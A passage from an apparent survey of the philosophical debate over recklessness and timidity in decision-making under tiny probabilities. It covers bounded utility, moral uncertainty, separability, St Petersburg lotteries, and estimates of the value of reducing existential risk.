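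Suppose first that nobody knows which of the five people is on the small island, and that each is equally likely to be there. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If it heads for the large island, each has a 4/5 chance of being there and, if there, a 1/3 chance of rescue, which makes 4/15. Heading for the large island gives all five a better chance, so it is the better option by the *Greater-Chance Principle*.

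Now suppose we know who is where. The boat saves the same number of people in calm or stormy weather as before, and only their identities may differ. Kowalczyk uses three further premises to carry the verdict over:

- **Impartiality:** saving some people is as good as saving an equal number of others.
- **Statewise Indifference:** two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible state of the world.
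- **Transitivity:** this applies to "at least as good as".

The same reasoning works for n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching it. The large island is better whenever p times m is greater than n. If the small island has 1,000 inhabitants and the chance of reaching the large one is one in a million, the large island is better when it has more than a billion inhabitants.

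None of the premises is about how to trade the size of a benefit against its probability for a single person. Each person has a higher or lower chance of the same good, survival. So someone who ignores small chances in their own life could accept the argument, and so could someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off. But the conclusion is only about which option is better, and Kowalczyk allows that a similar argument about what the captain ought to do might be less compelling.

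A defender of bounded utility has to reject the Greater-Chance Principle. Suppose saving y people has utility y/(y + 1). One sure rescue then has an expected utility of 0.5, and a 1/3 chance of four rescues has about 0.27, so the boat should head for the small island. It should do so even when nobody knows who is on which island, although this gives all five people a worse chance of rescue. Bounded utility can therefore favour an option that is worse for everyone, which goes further than Kosonen's case of Alice, where the favoured option is better for no one.

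Kowalczyk's premises contradict each other when infinitely many people might be affected. Suppose an infinite row of people is in danger and there are two ways to help. The first has a 1/3 chance of saving the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second has a 1/3 chance of saving only the second person, a 2/9 chance of saving only the next two, a 4/27 chance of saving only the four after that, and so on. The first person is certain to survive under the first option and certain to die under the second, and everyone else has twice the chance of survival under the first. By the Greater-Chance Principle, the first option is better. But both options have the same probabilities of saving the same numbers of people, so by the other premises they are equally good. As in the St Petersburg gamble, the expected number of people saved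 is infinite under both options.

Kowalczyk responds by restricting either the Greater-Chance Principle or Statewise Indifference to finite cases, and says there is no fact about which one to restrict. Kowalczyk models this on Galileo's puzzle about whether there are fewer square numbers than whole numbers. The squares are only some of the whole numbers, but we can pair each whole number with its square. We could use either comparison to extend the idea of "fewer" to infinite collections, and both give the same answers for finite ones. Likewise, Kowalczyk suggests, there are several equally good ways to extend "better than" to infinite cases, and recklessness about rescues is true on all of them.

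This response persuades only people who already accept all four premises in finite cases. A bounded theory violates the Greater-Chance Principle even with five people, and needs no special restriction for the infinite row. Goodsell, who supports unbounded utility, proved a similar result about a related principle, *Anteriority*, on which two prospects are equally good if they give each possible person the same chances of the same levels of welfare. Goodsell concluded that Anteriority is false and argued for unbounded utility without relying on it.

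### Moral uncertainty

Someone may find timidity more plausible than recklessness without being certain of it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular view of moral uncertainty, even slight credence in a reckless theory makes a person's preferences reckless.

Suppose you give some credence to each of several moral theories, and each ranks prospects by expected utility with its own utility function u_i. Your own preferences also follow expected utility, with a function u. Finally, suppose your preferences satisfy a *Pareto condition*. If every theory you give credence to ranks A at least as high as B, you do not prefer B, and if at least one of them also ranks A higher, you prefer A. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about combining people's preferences then implies that

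u = α_1u_1 + α_2u_2 + … + α_nu_n,

where every weight α_i is positive. If one of the u_i is unbounded, and all the theories agree that more of the good in question is better, then u is unbounded too. So your preferences are reckless.

Suppose you are almost sure that saving y people has utility y/(y + 10), but give a little credence to a theory on which it has utility y. If the second theory's weight is only a trillionth of the first's, your utility function is y/(y + 10) + y/10^12. Saving 1,000 people for sure then has an expected utility of about 0.99, while a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^19 people has an expected utility of about 10. A smaller positive weight would only raise the number of people needed, so the argument does not require any particular method of comparing the stakes across theories.

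It is hard to give unbounded theories zero credence, since total utilitarianism is one of them. Beckstead and Thomas therefore see the result as a challenge to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty. One response is *My Favourite Theory*, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended. It says your preferences should match the theory you find most likely, so a reckless theory influences them only if it is the one you find most likely. Another response is to deny that there are norms about how preferences should reflect moral uncertainty, as externalists such as Brian Weatherson might.

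Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, asks whether the expected-value approach can work without these responses. Baker examines the version from William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, which tells people to maximise expected *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the moral reasons for an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord had suggested using whatever solution works for ordinary uncertainty. Baker objects that we can't simply assume bounded value, because some of the theories we take seriously are unbounded. Risk weighting does not help either, unless it reduces small probabilities to zero, and then it has the same problems as ignoring them.

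Baker takes more seriously the idea of converting each theory's scores into a utility with an upper limit before averaging them. Suppose you are 99.999% confident in a moderate theory on which two options score 10 and 5, while on a fanatical theory they score 5 and 1,000,000. Without a cap, the expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the fanatical theory determines the choice. With a smooth cap that limits utility to 100, they become about 9.97 and 5, so the first option, which is better on the moderate theory, comes out ahead.

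But the cap also removes real differences in stakes. Suppose a theory with 49% credence puts the first option ahead by 100,000, and a theory with 51% credence puts the second ahead by 10,000. After capping, both differences are about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory. Someone uncertain about morality may also be uncertain whether to use a cap. If they weigh that uncertainty by the stakes, the uncapped method could itself dominate the decision.

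Another proposal is to ignore theories that we know to be false, but Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes theory to be false. For any moral theory, there is another that ranks all options the same way for the same reasons, but multiplies the stakes by a huge number. It is hard to find evidence for one over the other.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also discuss rescaling the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. This stops the fanatical theory from dominating the decision, but it removes differences in stakes that should matter. Baker's example is a person whose credence is split evenly between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that advises everyone to take it easy. After rescaling, both count equally in deciding how the person spends their time and money. My Favourite Theory also neglects stakes, since it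 follows the theory with the most credence, even by a slight margin, however much is at stake on the other view.

Baker concludes that the approach is much less plausible than its non-fanatical rivals, which also include a "moral parliament" where delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. Supporters could still defend the approach by keeping the cap and holding that people who are unsure about decision theory should follow the correct theory, whatever they believe. They would then have to explain why people should hedge against being wrong about morality but not against being wrong about how to hedge.

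## Distant lives and the astronomical future

Timid theories make the ranking of our options depend on lives that nobody can affect. If value has a ceiling, how much a good deed adds depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so partly on what has happened in remote galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to accept that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be of trivial value just because a lot of great things happened far away and long ago.

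The problem arises for every timid theory, whether or not it involves a ceiling. Consider three prospects that lead to different numbers of good lives:

| Prospect | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let q be at most a trillionth of p, and let N be a trillion times n. Compared with B, C has a very slightly lower chance of producing any lives (p instead of p + q), but produces over a trillion times as many if it succeeds. By the definition of timidity, there must be some case like this in which C is not better than B.

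Suppose that the n lives in A are in another galaxy, and that nothing we do affects whether they exist. Then A is the outcome if we create nobody. Choosing B gives us a tiny probability q of creating n lives, and choosing C gives us a probability p of creating N lives. C offers a trillion times as many new lives at a trillion times the probability, but a timid theory still implies that C is no better than B.

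For example, let y lives be worth y/(y + 1), and suppose there is a 10% chance that the other galaxy contains 10^15 good lives. C creates 10^27 lives if that galaxy is inhabited, but in that case the world's value is already within 10^-15 of its ceiling of 1, so C raises expected value by less than 10^-16. B has a 10^-13 chance of creating 10^15 lives, but it creates them when the other galaxy is empty, so it raises expected value by about 10^-13, a thousand times as much.

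Giving less weight to distant lives would not remove the problem, because the unaffected lives could be nearby instead. But the example relies on the coincidence that the distant lives exist in exactly the cases where C would succeed.

### Russell's lotteries

The general principle behind this argument is *separability*, which says that adding the same unaffected background to two prospects does not change which is better. Russell (2023) shows in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that separability leads to recklessness if all that matters is the number of happy lives. But on the same assumption, separability contradicts *stochastic dominance*, one of the least controversial principles in decision theory.

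Under stochastic dominance, one prospect is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for at least one outcome, a higher chance. Under a related principle, two prospects are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, even if they depend on different coin tosses.

Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2^n happy lives if the first tails comes on toss n. We also toss a separate bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, lottery X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. Lottery Y does the same with heads and tails swapped.

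| Bonus coin, first tails | Probability | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, toss 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, toss 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, toss 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, toss 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, toss 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, toss 3 | 1/16 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, a 1/8 chance of creating seven, and so on. A lottery that always creates one life fewer than W has the same odds, so W is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason.

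If one lottery is run here and another in a distant galaxy, separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and W there, which is better than X here and Y there. So W + W would have to be better than X + Y. But the two always create the same number of lives, since the last two columns of the table match in every row and the pattern continues for later tosses.

Beckstead and Thomas anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they objected to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell answers that if separability is false in general, we should lose much of our confidence in our judgments about particular cases too.

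*Simple separability*, a version of separability restricted to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, is consistent with stochastic dominance. The distant-galaxy argument needs nothing stronger, since A, B and C have at most two outcomes each. But separability was attractive because distant events seem irrelevant if we can't affect them, and that reasoning doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. Russell leaves open whether simple separability is true. The lotteries therefore don't refute Beckstead and Thomas's judgment about B and C, but they do take away the most natural explanation of it.

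Someone could instead keep full separability and deny that only the number of lives matters. Russell describes a theory on which the value of the lives in each galaxy has an upper limit, and total value is the sum across galaxies. The theory satisfies separability and stochastic dominance and is not reckless. Its drawback is that value depends on where people live. If y lives in a galaxy are worth y/(y + 1), one life in each of two galaxies is worth 1 in total, which is more than any finite number of lives in a single galaxy.

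### Ancient Egypt

Ethicists have long used a similar argument against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses the same idea to argue for recklessness, while accepting that Russell has refuted full separability.

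Wilkinson does not think simple separability is the right replacement. It would still allow our choices today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg gamble. It also would not help much in practice, since our uncertainty about the past usually covers infinitely many possible values. Even if we knew that the total value of events in ancient Egypt was between 0 and 1,000, it could be any of infinitely many values in that range.

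Wilkinson's alternative applies only when the background is *independent* of both options, meaning that we would learn nothing about the background from how the options turned out. This excludes Russell's lotteries. It also excludes the original distant-galaxy case, so the argument for recklessness has to proceed differently.

Suppose we can save one life for sure or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000. We are also very uncertain about the value of everything we can't affect. Our probabilities for it follow a smooth curve with a peak in the middle and long tails, spread over tens of thousands of lives' worth of value in each direction. (For the figures below, it is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000.)

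For any given level of total value, saving one life determines whether the world reaches it only if the background falls short by no more than one life. The long shot has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but if it succeeds, it makes the difference whenever the background falls short by up to 2,000 lives. Since the background's probability curve changes little over that distance, the background is nearly 2,000 times as likely to fall in the wider range. The long shot therefore raises the chance of reaching the level by at least 1.8 times as much as the sure rescue.

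This holds at every level, so the long shot plus the background stochastically dominates the sure rescue plus the background. If an independent background doesn't affect which option is better, the long shot must also be better on its own. The same method works for smaller probabilities if the payoffs are larger and the background is more uncertain, so it leads to recklessness.

Wilkinson defends the independence principle by imagining that we learn exactly how the background turned out. Whatever we learned, we would face the same two options, with the same fixed amount added to every outcome. If one option is better in each of these cases, it should be better before we learn anything. The principle behind this last step is weaker than Countable Sure-Thing, which reckless theories must reject because of St Petersburg gambles.

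Wilkinson acknowledges that the argument proves much more than recklessness. Together with stochastic dominance, the independence principle implies nearly everything in expected value theory. It rules out even mild risk aversion, such as preferring to save ten people for sure over an even chance of saving 21 or nobody. Anyone who thinks that preference is reasonable already has a reason to reject the principle, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

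A weaker assumption is that a background we know *for certain* makes no difference. Russell shows that this too is hard to combine with timidity. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is −2^-n, which approaches 0 as n grows. Adding a fixed number of background lives multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number, so it never changes a ranking. But if we represent unhappy lives with negative values of n, ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and adding more lowers utility without limit, so the theory is timid about happy lives but negatively reckless about unhappy ones.

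Russell proves that something like this must happen given a few further assumptions. The main one is a finite *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two options are equally good supposing some claim is false, the comparison between them depends only on what happens if the claim is true. Buchak's theory and tail discounting both violate this principle, so the result does not apply to them.

### Bostrom's estimate

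These questions matter in practice because the future could be enormous. In a 2013 passage that Tarsney quotes, Nick Bostrom estimated that an interstellar civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being correct. Even so, he wrote, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential.)

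Bostrom's printed figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is 10^20, but his inputs give a larger number. One per cent of 10^52 lives is 10^50, and multiplying that by the 10^-20 reduction in risk gives an expected gain of 10^30 lives. In an online forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader also couldn't make sense of the printed figure.

If every life adds the same value, expected value theory ranks this reduction in risk above saving 10^29 people for sure. Some reckless theories do not, because recklessness guarantees only that *some* finite payoff is large enough, and 10^52 lives might not be. For example, let the utility of saving y lives be the natural logarithm of 1 + y, which has no upper limit. Saving one person for sure then has a utility of about 0.7. The chance that Bostrom's figure is right and that the reduction makes the difference is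 10^-22, so the reduction's expected utility is only about 10^-20. For the reduction to be better than saving one person for sure, the number of future lives would need about 3 × 10^21 digits.

The long shot seems easier to dismiss on timid theories. If saving y people has utility y/(y + 1), saving one person for certain is worth 0.5, and a 10^-22 chance of saving any number is worth less than 10^-22. A tail discounter with any of the thresholds mentioned earlier ignores such a chance. But these calculations treat the choice as one between a sure gain and a tiny chance of a good future, as if humanity were otherwise certain to die out.

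### Small changes to middling risks

Tarsney points out that real choices rarely look like that. The probabilities of success with and without your action are usually middling, and only the difference between them is tiny. For example, a candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote makes that chance slightly higher. Likewise, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving, and a donation might raise it very slightly.

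Someone who thinks it absurd to give up a large sure benefit for a tiny chance of a greater one will probably feel the same about these cases. They might hold that saving 1,000 extra people whatever happens is always better than shifting a one-in-a-million probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better that outcome is. Tarsney proved that any rule of this kind leads to circular preferences.

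To keep the table short, suppose the rule applies to shifts of one third instead of one millionth. The three states are equally likely, and the entries are numbers of lives saved.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| P1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| P2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| P3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

P0 and P1 each improve on a starting point that saves nobody in state 1 and 4,000 people in the other two states. P1 saves 1,000 more people in every state. P0 raises the number in state 1 from zero to 4,000, which shifts a third of the probability to the better outcome. The rule ranks P1 above P0. By the same reasoning, P2 is better than P1, and P3 is better than P2. But P3 saves 3,000 people for sure and P0 saves 4,000 for sure, so P0 is better than P3.

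For shifts of one millionth, the same construction needs a million states and a million steps. The theorem assumes only that every outcome could be at least slightly better, that a better outcome for sure is preferable to a worse one for sure, and that preferences don't run in a circle. Tarsney thinks the last assumption is the easiest to give up, partly because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores differences below 10^-15 can avoid circles of fewer than 10^15 steps, so they are hard to exploit with a money pump. But he still considers giving up the assumption a serious drawback.

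Standard theories with bounded utility satisfy all three assumptions, so they must sometimes rank a tiny shift in probability above a large sure benefit. Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that utility is 0 if the catastrophe happens and almost 1, the upper limit, if it doesn't. A sure benefit to people alive today adds 10^-10 if the catastrophe happens and practically nothing otherwise, because utility is then so close to the limit. This raises expected utility by 0.1 × 10^-10, or 10^-11. Reducing the risk by more than 10^-11 is better.

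So bounded utility can favour the far future even when we can barely affect it. But in this example it doesn't favour Bostrom's reduction of 10^-20, which is a billion times too small. The comparison also depends on how safe humanity already is. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% instead of 10%, the sure benefit would matter even less, and a reduction of just over 10^-13 would be enough.

In a 2026 book, Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to such choices. We may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that ranks better outcomes higher, or have no settled preference between some long shots and sure gains. But he thinks it is irrational to be fully reckless, because of the problems raised by St Petersburg gambles, or to refuse every tiny shift in probability, because that leads to circular preferences.

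Tarsney also argues that this freedom matters less in practice than it seems to. Like Wilkinson, he appeals to the fact that we are very uncertain about the value of lives we can't affect, including those of past people and animals. If the value of the world is the sum of the value of all lives, this uncertainty often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Any theory that respects stochastic dominance, even a timid one, then requires choosing that option. Unlike Wilkinson, Tarsney keeps the unaffected lives in the comparison, so he doesn't need separability.

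Roughly, a long shot with an astronomical payoff dominates a sure gain if its probability is greater than the sure gain divided by the spread of the background. If the middle half of our probability distribution for the background spanned a trillion lives' worth of value, a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of the payoff could dominate saving one life for sure, but a 10^-20 chance could not. Tarsney thinks donations to reduce existential risk probably pass this test. But he doesn't think it requires people to avoid restaurants and concerts for life in case they are unknowingly carrying a pathogen that could end humanity.

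### Discounting and the far future

Kosonen reaches a similar practical conclusion about ignoring small chances in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, according to a forum summary. It is unclear whether a simple threshold would exclude extinction from consideration, because the chance that an asteroid wipes us out on a particular day is below any plausible threshold, but the chance of extinction from any cause this century is not. Tail discounting doesn't exclude extinction as long as there is a reasonable chance of something better and of something worse, such as a future with more suffering than happiness.

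Tail discounting therefore leaves Bostrom's calculation largely intact. As in Barrett's research example, a payoff that already has about a 1% chance is not extreme enough to be discounted, so shifting a probability of 10^-20 from extinction to survival counts in full.

A discounter might reply that the future is much smaller once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as settling space. Kosonen compares what $10,000 could achieve. Given to the Against Malaria Foundation, it would save about 2.5 lives. Dividing 2.5 by Kosonen's estimates of the reduction in extinction risk gives the number of future people needed for each alternative to do as well:

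| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk | Future people needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

If the population stays at 11 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be about 12 trillion future people in the next 87,000 years, 140 trillion in a million years and 140,000 trillion in a billion years. AI safety comes out ahead in all three futures, preventing pandemics in the second and third, and detecting asteroids only in the third. None of these figures requires people to leave Earth. The comparisons assume that every future life counts equally, so they don't apply to a theory that puts a ceiling on value.

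A discounter could also ignore any sufficiently small chance of *making a difference*, as on Barrett's preferred view. One person's donation would then count for nothing. Kosonen objects that this can lead to disaster when many people act. If a million interceptors each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping an asteroid, launching all of them would almost certainly save the planet, but someone who considered each one separately and ignored its chance would launch none.

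Kosonen therefore suggests looking at what a group can achieve together. On a cautious estimate, spending a billion dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A commenter on the forum summary asks why someone who cares only about outcomes should consider this collective probability when they control only their own donation. This is a good objection, but it doesn't justify ignoring small differences. Doing so still leaves the planet undefended when one person controls all the interceptors and decides on them one at a time.

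### Finite and infinite aims

Reckless theories also imply infinity obsession, which makes even 10^52 lives unimportant next to any chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that seeking finite payoffs may still recommend much the same actions as seeking infinite ones. They borrow Bostrom's term *empirical stabilising assumption* for a factual claim that, if true, makes what is best for finite payoffs broadly the same as what is best overall.

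The claim is that the pursuit of finite value and the pursuit of infinite value both favour helping our descendants survive and flourish. This is good on finite grounds because so many people could live in the future, and on infinite grounds because a flourishing civilisation would be better placed to achieve an infinite payoff, if one is possible. It is hard to see how we could pursue infinite payoffs today except by making our descendants more capable in general.

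Even if this is right, the reasons for acting would change, as they did for not smoking. The main reason to prevent climate change might be that doing so slightly raises the chance that someone eventually finds a way to create infinite value. The much more likely benefit to many future generations would hardly count.
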